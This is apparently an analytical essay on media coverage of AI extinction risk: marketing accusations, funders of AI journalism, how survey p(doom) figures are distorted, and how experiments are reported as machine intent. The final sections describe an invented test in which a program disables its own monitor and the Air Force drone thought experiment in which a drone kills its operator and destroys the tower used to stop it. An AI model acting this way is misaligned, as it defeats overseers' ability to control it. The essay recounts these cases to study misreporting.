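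In this sense, criti-hype is a fault of critics, who believe too much of what companies tell them. The marketing charge is the stronger claim that companies want the criticism. In June 2023 VICE's *CYBER* podcast interviewed Vinsel for an episode called "Big tech wants you to think AI will kill us all", with a joke in the introduction that people say such things "when they're selling something". Vinsel made a different objection in 2024, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*: that critical academics study fashionable new technologies and neglect the ones that hurt people now. This is close to the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces concern about its present harms.

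A warning is criti-hype only if it inflates the technology's power. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* supports the charge of inflation with work from 2022 and 2023 about AI that did not work as advertised. AI has since improved so much that some claims that were inflated then no longer are, so a critic who uses the term today has to show that the particular claim is false.

Newport calls the companies' behaviour "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, which summarises the op-ed, Newport argues that if the companies believe their products could devastate the economy or wipe out humanity, they should stop work at once and try to make everyone else stop. If they don't believe it, Newport argues, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. Newport suggests several motives for doing so, such as making a company's technology look powerful before it sells shares to the public, or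 recruiting engineers who themselves worry about doom. David Sacks, an investor and AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would hold back newer competitors.

But the dilemma leaves out the possibility that a company's leaders may sincerely believe both that AI is very dangerous and that, if they stopped, less careful developers would carry on without them. Anthropic takes roughly this view in its report. Newport rejects it as an excuse, arguing that AI is a set of products that companies choose to build. The belief is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building AI, but people often sincerely believe convenient things, so a company that warns about AI while developing it may mean what it says.

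Newport also asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that the company could do nothing about it. No normal company would talk like that, Newport argues. The comparison counts against the idea that warnings are good marketing, because a truck that catches fire is a worse truck. But an AI system able to wipe out humanity would have to be extremely capable, and AI companies sell capability.

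Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, uses that difference to make the charge more carefully. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly at valuations of a trillion dollars. Investors paying that much want a very powerful technology, and few sound more powerful than one that could end civilisation. Coxon had insisted that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". Serazio answers that the risk can be real and the warning can still help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

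This version does not require anyone to lie, which makes it more plausible than Newport's second case but also harder to test. Serazio's own research on more than seventy AI commercials gives it only partial support. The commercials emphasise efficiency and empowerment, showing AI organising book clubs or writing a child's fan letter. Companies apparently don't expect fear to sell subscriptions, so if doom works as a sales pitch, it probably works on investors and recruits. A test would have to separate the effect of warnings on investment from the effects of new models and new revenue, which also attract investors.

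Many of the people who warn about AI do not run AI companies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a paper on managing extreme AI risks whose authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Another author, Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist behind the disease experiment, had no AI product to promote. Academics have reputations and research grants to protect, so they have some stake, but the prospect of a share sale does not explain why they signed. Former employees may give up unvested shares by leaving, but any shares they keep still gain from excitement about AI.

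The worry is also older than the companies. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the year before OpenAI was founded, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Some of the people who later built AI companies had read this work. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many of these arguments developed, as saying that the forum's ideas had "clearly" influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. Habryka has an interest in saying so, but the dates alone show that the industry did not invent the story, though companies may well have amplified it. Ball argues that the industry imposed the story on the public, yet also mentions Bostrom's book and Stephen Hawking's earlier warnings.

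*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) uses a similar argument about timing to defend Musk against critics who accuse him of raising fears to increase sales. It replies that Musk gave 10 million dollars to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made that accusation. This argument is weaker, because the date of an accusation is poor evidence of when a motive arose.

A source's motive does not settle whether a claim is true. Yann LeCun put the probability of doom below 1 per cent in 2023 while working for Meta, which builds AI and would bear the cost of strict rules. If a financial interest refuted a claim, it would refute LeCun's estimate as well as Anthropic's warnings. A reporter who sees a motive can reasonably check the claim more carefully and look for someone without that motive who has examined the same evidence.

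### Donors and the Tarbell Center

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Freethink article, makes a different complaint, about the people who pay for warnings from outside the industry. She argues that reporters quote predictions of catastrophe without mentioning the two overlapping movements that promoted them. One is rationalism, which developed around LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing and aims to improve how people reason. The other is effective altruism, whose followers try to direct charitable money to where it will do the most good. Many of them reason that even a small chance of human extinction deserves a great deal of money and attention.

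Weiss-Blatt names three main funders: the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. According to Weiss-Blatt, the three are together responsible for hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in a single cryptocurrency donation in 2021, which gives it more influence than a small charity would have.

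The article recommends that reporters provide context by asking who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. It also recommends that they stop presenting the future as a choice between utopia and apocalypse, and explain what AI can and can't do. Its other recommendations are to avoid describing machines in terms of human motives, feelings or intentions (anthropomorphism), and to give more space to balanced voices with evidence than to the loudest pessimists.

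The questions about context are the most useful part, because a reporter can ask them of anyone. But Weiss-Blatt applies them mainly to one side, arguing that the two "are not the same" because optimists build AI while "doomsayers" try to stop them. Optimists also make unprovable predictions and use them to raise money. The advice about balanced voices needs care, since a moderate tone is not evidence. A newspaper that always preferred the middle would mislead its readers if the evidence favoured one extreme. Weiss-Blatt's belief that dystopian stories far outweigh utopian ones rests partly on British headlines from early 2023, which were unusually gloomy.

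Some of the donors also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which opened in 2022, places reporters in newsrooms and awards grants for individual stories. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the Future of Life Institute and a fund for effective altruist projects among the center's funders, along with Coefficient Giving, the foundation that manages Moskovitz's fortune and was formerly called Open Philanthropy.

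Tarbell Center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* describes a fellowship with ten weeks of training followed by nine months in a newsroom. Most fellows receive $60,000 to $80,000, and experienced ones up to $110,000. Earlier fellows worked at *The Guardian*, Bloomberg, *Time* and NBC News. CASW's *DEADLINE: Tarbell Grants for AI Journalism* describes separate grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for journalism on subjects such as AI policy and the conduct of leading AI companies.

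The centre promises "editorial independence" to the journalists it supports. Its executive director, Cillian Crosson, says that it never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and that fellows answer to their newsrooms. The centre also publishes Transformer, an outlet with more detailed rules. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), funders do not choose or review stories, reporters disclose the connection when they write about a funder, and staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover. The document also states Transformer's belief that there is a "non-negligible chance" that AI is about to reshape society radically, and that it could bring society-wide risks.

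A dispute in late 2025 tested these arrangements. NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025) reported in *Exclusive / AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC because the reporter was a Tarbell fellow and the story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's funders. OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. NBC quietly added a disclosure, which should have been there from the start because the institute was both a subject of the story and an indirect source of the reporter's pay.

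The education writer Stephen Downes makes the broader criticism that Tarbell exercises its influence when it picks the fellows, whatever happens afterwards. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile and openly partisan article, makes the same point about the grants, which it says average more than $7,600 per story. Independent judges score the applications, but Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. According to the Washington Examiner, Tarbell says on its website that it assesses fellowship applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". It also advertised the fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers are more likely than most to worry about extinction.

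The selection argument is good but limited. A newsroom that gets an extra AI reporter at no cost will probably publish more about AI, which is an agenda-setting effect even if every article is fair. Finding out whether the articles are also more alarming would require comparing fellows' stories with those of other reporters at the same outlets, which The Dossier does not do. Tani found that fellows had produced real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic, but advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Tani's outlet, Semafor, had briefly taken on a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

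Outside funding of this kind is common. Foundations have given nonprofit journalism $11 billion worldwide since 2009, according to figures in CJR. Report for America, which also places reporters in newsrooms, similarly promises in its *Fundraising Guidelines* that donors will have no influence over stories. The American Press Institute advises newsrooms never to let funders review articles before publication or dictate conclusions. Tarbell's stated rules meet that standard, but the standard mostly concerns control over individual stories and does little to limit a funder's power to decide which subjects get more reporters.

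### Money from the AI industry

AI companies also pay news organisations, and in larger sums. By January 2025 OpenAI had ties to 19 publishers and journalism organisations, including the Associated Press, *The Atlantic* and *Le Monde*. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) reported that the company had also begun to fund newsrooms directly, starting with Axios in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville.

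In 2023 OpenAI announced a $5 million partnership with the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. It then joined Microsoft in backing the Lenfest Institute's $10 million programme for big-city newspapers, as Nieman Lab reported in *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024). *The Seattle Times* planned to use AI to sell advertisements. The institute later added ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that wanted AI to sort tips from readers. In July 2026 OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits to use its technology. In *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), an OpenAI executive told Axios, which also received money from OpenAI, that such partnerships served the company's mission and were not a commercial necessity.

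Most of this money pays for local news or for using AI, whereas Tarbell pays for reporting about AI, so it is less likely to affect coverage of AI risk directly. But a publisher that depends on an AI company for income or software has a reason to avoid offending it, and that pressure falls on the executives who set newsroom budgets. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) cites research on Chinese journalists who worried about their independence and sought approval to report critically on potential AI partners. American and European newsrooms may not behave the same way, but critics raise the same worry about Tarbell. According to the Pulitzer Center, technology companies have often concentrated their journalism funding in places where they faced the most pressure from regulators.

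Many publishers accuse AI companies of using their copyrighted articles without permission, and chatbots may take away their readers. A newspaper can therefore have a financial reason to attack the AI industry as a whole, but also to be gentle with an AI company it has a deal with.

The industry also campaigns against regulation. Tani describes how OpenAI hired experienced Democrats to lobby in California and Republicans to lobby in Washington, while people who favour fast AI development encouraged journalists to investigate effective altruists' influence on Democratic politicians. Investors on that side dismiss some warnings as science fiction and argue that companies are already balancing safety against competition with China. These are also claims about the future, so Weiss-Blatt's questions apply to them. If a story mentions who funds the Future of Life Institute, it should also mention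 the shares held by an investor who calls extinction a fantasy. The legal threats that NBC reported could discourage groups from supplying criticism at all.

Tani also writes that OpenAI and its allies are trying to make media coverage of their industry less negative, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole industry markets itself through warnings of doom. Vicsek and colleagues found similar evidence in the American newspapers they studied, where articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product were mostly positive. Those articles came out before ChatGPT, and Anthropic may well use warnings differently from OpenAI, so the claim that the warnings are marketing has to be argued separately for each company.

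## How estimates of extinction risk become headlines

Many warnings of AI catastrophe come with a percentage. Each figure is the answer particular people gave to a particular question, which often included a condition or a date. Reporters who covered the best-known estimates mostly copied the numbers correctly, and their mistakes were about what the numbers measured.

### Half of AI researchers

In 2023 Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors asked readers of *The New York Times* to imagine boarding a plane that half its engineers had given a 10 per cent chance of crashing. They then reported that half of the over 700 researchers who had taken a survey about AI saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. In the shorter form that became popular, half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

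AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17 per cent. In the questionnaire, AI Impacts warned that many questions involved a lot of uncertainty and asked only for "current best guesses".

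In October 2023 the group repeated the survey with researchers from six conferences and journals instead of two, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the two years. The table shows the four questions that mention extinction. Its last column comes from the journal version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in 2025.

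| Probability of what? | 2022: people, median, mean | 2023: people, median, mean | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome "(e.g. human extinction)", assuming machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% | 47% |
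| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | Not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% | 41% |

The "over 700" in the essay is the number of people who replied to the survey in 2022, but only 162 of them answered the question whose median answer was 10 per cent. The others were not asked it, because AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions to keep the survey short. The 162 should therefore represent all the respondents fairly well, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

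A median of 10 per cent means that at least half the answers were 10 or higher and at least half were 10 or lower, so "Half of AI researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or less" would have been equally true. The popular claim could also be based on the broadest question, to which 48 per cent of respondents in 2022 answered at least 10 per cent. But that question covers every kind of "extremely bad" outcome, and a quarter of the respondents answered 0.

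None of the four questions is about extinction alone. AI Impacts concedes in its *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the method, that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind, and literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability they gave.

Grace, who leads the surveys, keeps a list of press coverage that includes a 2025 headline from *The Times*, "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity". The survey results don't support that headline. The typical respondent gave such an outcome about a one in twenty chance, or one in ten on the question about control.

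The question about control had the higher median, even though losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe and so can't be more likely than all the ways together. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that this might be noise, because different people had answered the two questions. The same gap appeared in 2023 with much larger groups, so noise is now a weaker explanation. AI Impacts also suggested that a more specific story seems more probable because it is easier to picture.

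The gap between the two medians looks bigger than it is because people tend to answer in round numbers, such as 5 or 10 per cent, and rarely say 7. In 2023, 47 per cent of respondents gave an answer of at least 10 per cent to one question, and 51 per cent did to the other. That difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median from 5 to 10 per cent, because the two shares fall on either side of half.

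### One set of answers, three headlines

The same survey can produce very different headlines, depending on how a newspaper summarises the answers. Suppose ten researchers estimate the probability of extinction, and their answers in per cent are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50. The median is 5, the mean is 10.3, and four of the ten answers are at least 10. One newspaper could print "Typical AI researcher sees 5 per cent risk of extinction", another "AI researchers put extinction risk at 10 per cent on average", and a third "Four in ten AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction".

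All three headlines are accurate. The single answer of 50 per cent pulls the mean well above the median, and a reader who sees only the median cannot tell that anyone answered so high. The best short report would give the median and the range, such as "researchers typically say 5 per cent, but their answers run from zero to 50 per cent".

The real surveys leave journalists just as much choice of headline. On the broadest question, the share of respondents giving a chance of at least 10 per cent fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023, which could support a headline about fading fears. But the averages hardly changed on the two narrower questions that Grace and colleagues repeated.

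The survey could also have supported an optimistic headline, since 68 per cent of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, so a story about optimistic researchers that omitted this would be as lopsided as one about doom.

Answers also depend on a question's conditions and dates. People answering the broadest question must assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, so someone who doubts this will happen could give a high answer and still not worry much. The two extinction questions from 2022 have no time limit. When the researchers added "within the next 100 years" in 2023, 41 per cent of people gave an answer of at least 10 per cent, compared with 47 per cent without the limit. None of the four questions is about the next ten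 years, so these surveys can't support a story about extinction by 2030.

### Who replied, and what they were asked

About five in six of the researchers contacted did not take part in either survey. If their opinions differ from those of the people who replied, the results suffer from non-response bias. Suppose 1,000 people receive a survey, 150 reply, and 75 of those, or half, give a risk of at least 10 per cent. The true share among all 1,000 is 7.5 per cent if none of the other 850 would have given such an answer, and 92.5 per cent if all of them would have. The response rate alone can't show where in that range the true share lies, so applying the respondents' figure to the whole group requires evidence that they resemble everyone else.

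AI Impacts has some good evidence that its 2023 survey did not mainly attract researchers who were already worried about AI risk. The invitation said the survey was about the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. It offered payment, which should attract people with no special interest in the subject, and 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. People who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate, 5 per cent, as everyone else. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than others and gave higher medians, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the results slightly more pessimistic. AI Impacts also points out that a larger survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of only 4 per cent.

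This makes it unlikely that the median was 5 per cent because worried researchers were more likely to respond. The sample could still be biased if researchers who think such predictions are worthless ignored the invitation. AI Impacts asked people who declined in 2024 to say why, but only a handful did.

Wording is probably a bigger problem than non-response. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are almost seventy years apart.

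Estimates of extinction risk may be even less stable. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered the usual way. AI Impacts replies that nobody has replicated this result, and that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who haven't. AI researchers are also more used to numbers than most people. Even so, it would be unwise to treat the 5 per cent figure as a measurement.

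The surveys do support the more modest claim that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk. Grace argues that people used to deny this, and the answers show they were wrong. In both years, a majority of respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. This finding about researchers' opinions would be newsworthy even if every estimate turned out to be badly wrong.

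### A third of experts and a "nuclear-level catastrophe"

The second well-known figure comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey about controversies in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Of the NLP specialists surveyed in May and June 2022, 36 per cent agreed with one of its statements, that it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

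Respondents could agree without thinking a catastrophe likely, since someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent could reasonably call it plausible. The 36 per cent also includes people who chose "weakly agree", which the instructions told respondents to pick if they leaned even slightly that way. Respondents never saw the phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe", which comes from a short label that Michael and colleagues wrote for their paper.

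The survey's reported results come from 327 people, about 5 per cent of the active NLP researchers it was meant to represent. Americans made up 58 per cent of respondents but 35 per cent of members of the field's main professional association. Twitter was the most common way respondents found the survey.

The figure reached the press through Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), a yearly collection of data about AI. Its summary states that "only 36%" of NLP researchers felt that AI decisions could cause such a catastrophe. It uses the short label and leaves out "plausible" and "this century". A few days later, Bove (2023) reported the figure for *Fortune* in *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, under a headline that turned "only 36%" into a warning and credited "a third of researchers" and "a new Stanford report". The article mentioned that an overwhelming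 majority of the researchers expected their field to do good, but it described NLP as the branch of computer science that develops AI, which made the respondents sound like experts on AI in general.

Other outlets changed it further. Fortune (2023) returned to the figure in May. Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe* repeated a version from Atlas VPN, a company that had no part in the survey. IFLScience, a popular science site, stayed much closer to the original. The table compares them.

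| Version | Who holds the view | What they believe | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 36% of 327 NLP researchers | It is plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | This century |
| Stanford HAI | 36% of NLP researchers | AI decisions could cause it | No date |
| Bove, headline | A third of researchers | AI could lead to it | No date |
| Fortune, May 2023 | 36% of AI and computer science researchers | Trusting advanced AI with important decisions could lead to it | No date |
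| Electronic Specifier | Over a third of "credible AI experts" | AI "will cause" it | This century |
| IFLScience, headline | A third of AI researchers | AI could cause outcomes on a par with nuclear war | This century |

The change from "could" to "will" is the worst of these, because it turns a possibility into a prediction. The Jerusalem Post made a different mistake by taking the label literally. It asked how AI could lead to "a nuclear catastrophe" and noted that the survey had not really explained this. No explanation was needed, because the survey mentioned nuclear war only to indicate how bad the catastrophe would be.

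Several outlets also attributed the survey to the wrong university. Futurism reported that Stanford had conducted it, although Stanford had only summarised it. Fox News correctly credited researchers from three universities, but it presented the view of 36 per cent of the 327 respondents as the view of 36 per cent of the whole NLP research community.

The 36 per cent figure may also understate concern. Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that they would have agreed with a statement milder than "all-out nuclear war", so the researchers concluded that more than 36 per cent were seriously worried about harm from AI. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions, because people choose its data and design and decide where to use it. Agreement was higher among women (46 per cent) and members of underrepresented minorities (53 per cent). Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups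 may have less faith in how people will manage dangerous technology because existing systems have already harmed them disproportionately.

### Personal estimates

Reporting can go wrong even with one person's estimate, which should be easier to report than a survey because there is only one person to quote. In late December 2024, an interviewer on BBC Radio 4 asked Geoffrey Hinton whether his view of a possible AI apocalypse had changed. The Indian broadcaster NDTV quotes his answer as "Not really, 10% to 20%" and reports it as the chance of extinction within thirty years. Hinton's earlier figure had been 10 per cent, and when the interviewer asked whether the odds had gone up, he replied, "If anything."

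Macao News' *AI's 'godfather' thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years* (2024) ran under a headline describing catastrophe as "more likely". Hinton's second answer and wider range partly support that description, but his "not really" does not, and readers of the headline would not guess he had said it.

In September 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) misdated the 10 to 20 per cent estimate to May 2023, when Hinton left Google. The 2024 reports give 10 per cent as the earlier figure. The error makes it look as if Hinton has repeated one estimate for years, when Hinton in fact raised its upper end after another year and a half of AI progress.

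The outcome described also changes between reports. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* refers in its headline to loss of control, which people might survive. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction beside Elon Musk's figure of up to 20 per cent and Dario Amodei's 25 per cent. Amodei's figure was the chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that leave most people alive. Such lists make the estimates look like answers to the same question.

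In a reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation post the same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans at "&gt;10% within the next decade". PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) kept the estimate's clear outcome, its time limit and its attribution to Hubinger.

Other outlets were less careful. Briefly's *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former employee, probably confusing him with Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by saying three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That fits Coxon, who wrote "by the end of the decade", but Hubinger gave a ten-year period, which ends in 2036. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence", but gives Hubinger's estimate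 as 10 per cent, omitting the "more than".

The meaning of a risk estimate depends heavily on the period it covers. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10 per cent chance of extinction in ten years would amount to about 27 per cent over thirty. Hubinger's estimate is therefore well above the one Hinton gave in 2024, but if a reporter leaves out the time limits, "more than 10 per cent" sounds lower than "10 to 20 per cent".

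Axios adds that people inside and outside the laboratories interpret these figures differently. Among AI researchers, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can express great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare it to the risk of a plane crash, and Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is misleading about the evidence, because engineers can calculate crash rates from millions of flights, while there is no record of past superintelligences. But it represents the stakes more fairly, since a person who sincerely believes in a 10 per cent chance of extinction has good reason to treat it as an emergency, however rough the number is.

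### Forecasters and newer panels

In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report a median of 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the 88 superforecasters. Fifteen specialists in existential risk had a median of 4.75 per cent. AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in prediction, while superforecasters built their record mostly on events in the near future.

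The superforecasters' figure is about a thirteenth of the 5 per cent that AI Impacts found, but the two are not directly comparable. Karger and colleagues asked only about extinction by a set date, while AI Impacts included permanent disempowerment and mostly set no deadline. The gap between superforecasters and AI experts is more informative because both groups answered the same question. It suggests that a reporter can change the headline number by a factor of eight by calling a different kind of expert. The superforecasters' track record on questions that resolve within a year or two is some reason to trust them, though it may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

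A more recent panel of forecasters was much gloomier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined how well they had predicted developments in 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 per cent chance that AI able to outdo humans at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Epoch AI compares them to junior AI professionals with views common in AI safety, so their answers can't represent forecasters or AI researchers in general. But their median predictions for tests of AI's ability to do AI research were mostly accurate, which is a reason not to dismiss them as simply overrating the technology.

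The large surveys of researchers are now old for such a fast-moving subject. AI Impacts ran another one in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. If a journalist writes in 2026 that "AI researchers think" there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the figure probably comes from answers given in October 2023, before most of the progress that has since alarmed people.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

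Editors may worry that admitting a number is uncertain will make readers trust a story less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of this. It reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, and some versions expressed the uncertainty in the figure, either as a numerical range or in words.

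Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of the drop, while a numerical range had little effect. For AI, this suggests that a newspaper could print "5 per cent, with answers from 0 to 50" and lose little credibility, whereas a vague remark that experts are unsure might damage its credibility more.

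The comparison is imperfect because a range around an immigration figure reflects the limits of measurement, which most readers accept, while a range of extinction estimates reflects disagreement between experts. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), Gustafson and Rice found that disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects on audiences, while uncertainty about measurements usually had neutral or positive ones. Reporting the spread of p(doom) figures may therefore reduce trust more than the BBC experiment implies.

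Hiding uncertainty can also damage trust when the facts change. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, found that people lost less trust after a finding was revised if they had been told from the start that it was uncertain. Estimates of AI risk change often. Joseph Carlsmith's roughly doubled in thirteen months, and a newspaper that had presented the first figure as established science would have had to explain the change.

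## How tests and thought experiments are reported as machine intent

News reports of experiments often get the result right but leave out the circumstances that produced it. A description of what a program did can then turn into a story about what it wanted. In the invented Larkmoor test, for example, a program switches off its own monitor after being ordered to finish the job at any cost. One newspaper might shorten Larkmoor's technical report to "AI switches off its own monitor", which leaves out the order. Another might write "AI fights off human control", which adds an intention. A website might then put a picture from *The Terminator* above the story, and a dozen others might copy the website without opening the technical report.

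Real stories do not always take these steps in order, and sometimes the source takes the first ones before any journalist is involved.

### The Facebook chatbots

In June 2017 Facebook's AI researchers published a paper about teaching chatbots to negotiate. Pacheco's *Media Representation of Artificial Intelligence* describes the experiment and its press coverage. Two programs called Alice and Bob learned from records of people bargaining, then practised with each other. They divided up hats, balls and books, and scored points for good deals. The programs earned no points for proper English, according to eWeek's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, and they drifted into a clipped version of it that people could not follow. That made them useless for negotiating with humans, so the researchers stopped and started again with a rule requiring standard English.

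*The Atlantic* covered the paper the day after it came out, and early stories mostly just reported the research. Six weeks later the tone changed. Pacheco collected 17 English-language stories from that summer, 53 per cent of which appeared on 31 July or 1 August. Their headlines contained words such as "creepy", "kill" and "pulls plug". The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language* (2017) found one headline about engineers who "panic" and another about "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins", a reference to the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. *The Standard* illustrated its story with an image from one of the films. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

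Of the five points in the test for distortion, the reports changed conditions and intent most. They left out that the scoring did not reward the chatbots for using English, and they described an efficient shorthand as a secret language. They also said Facebook's researchers had acted out of fear, when the researchers had wanted usable chatbots. The researchers had not claimed that the chatbots were dangerous, so the alarming claim had no source.

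Outlets also copied one another. The Blaze's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they begin speaking their own language* (2017) took its story from The Independent, including the claim that the programs spoke "a language only they knew". The Blaze's photo caption gave the real reason for the shutdown, which was that Facebook wanted the programs to speak to humans. The Independent's article now includes the same explanation and adds that the researchers had not panicked, "as has been suggested elsewhere".

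Some of the debunking went slightly too far. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) objected that Facebook had only reprogrammed the system, not shut it down. But Facebook did stop the conversations, and its spokesperson told eWeek that the researchers had done so because the private language "wasn't what they set out to investigate". "Shut down" was therefore a fair description, although the reported reason was false.

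Pacheco also found that 36 per cent of the stories combined a balanced or accurate text with a more sensational headline. The BBC, for example, put a careful article under the headline "The 'creepy Facebook AI' story". The percentage is rough because one researcher judged only 17 stories. The sample also leaves out republished articles, so it understates the copying. Like the newspapers, Pacheco attributes thought to the chatbots, writing that Alice and Bob "realized" that simpler language would save time. The training process rewarded quick deals, which is enough to explain the shorthand.

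### The Air Force drone

In May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference on air combat in London. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the audience about a drone that scored points for destroying missile sites. A human operator had to approve each strike and sometimes refused. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said, according to the society's account. When the trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it. Hamilton spoke in the past tense and said "we" had trained the drone in simulation.

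The Air Force had never run such a simulation. Vice reported the story and then updated it overnight, according to its log of updates. At 8.37 on the evening of 1 June, Vice put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that nobody had died. Just before one in the morning, it added the Air Force's denial. By 7.30 it had a statement from the society saying that Hamilton "misspoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

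Hamilton described something that might plausibly happen one day as something that had already happened, so the claim was false before any journalist reported it. Articles that repeated it and made clear that it concerned a simulation represented him accurately. The journalists' mistake was to publish before anyone had confirmed that the test took place.

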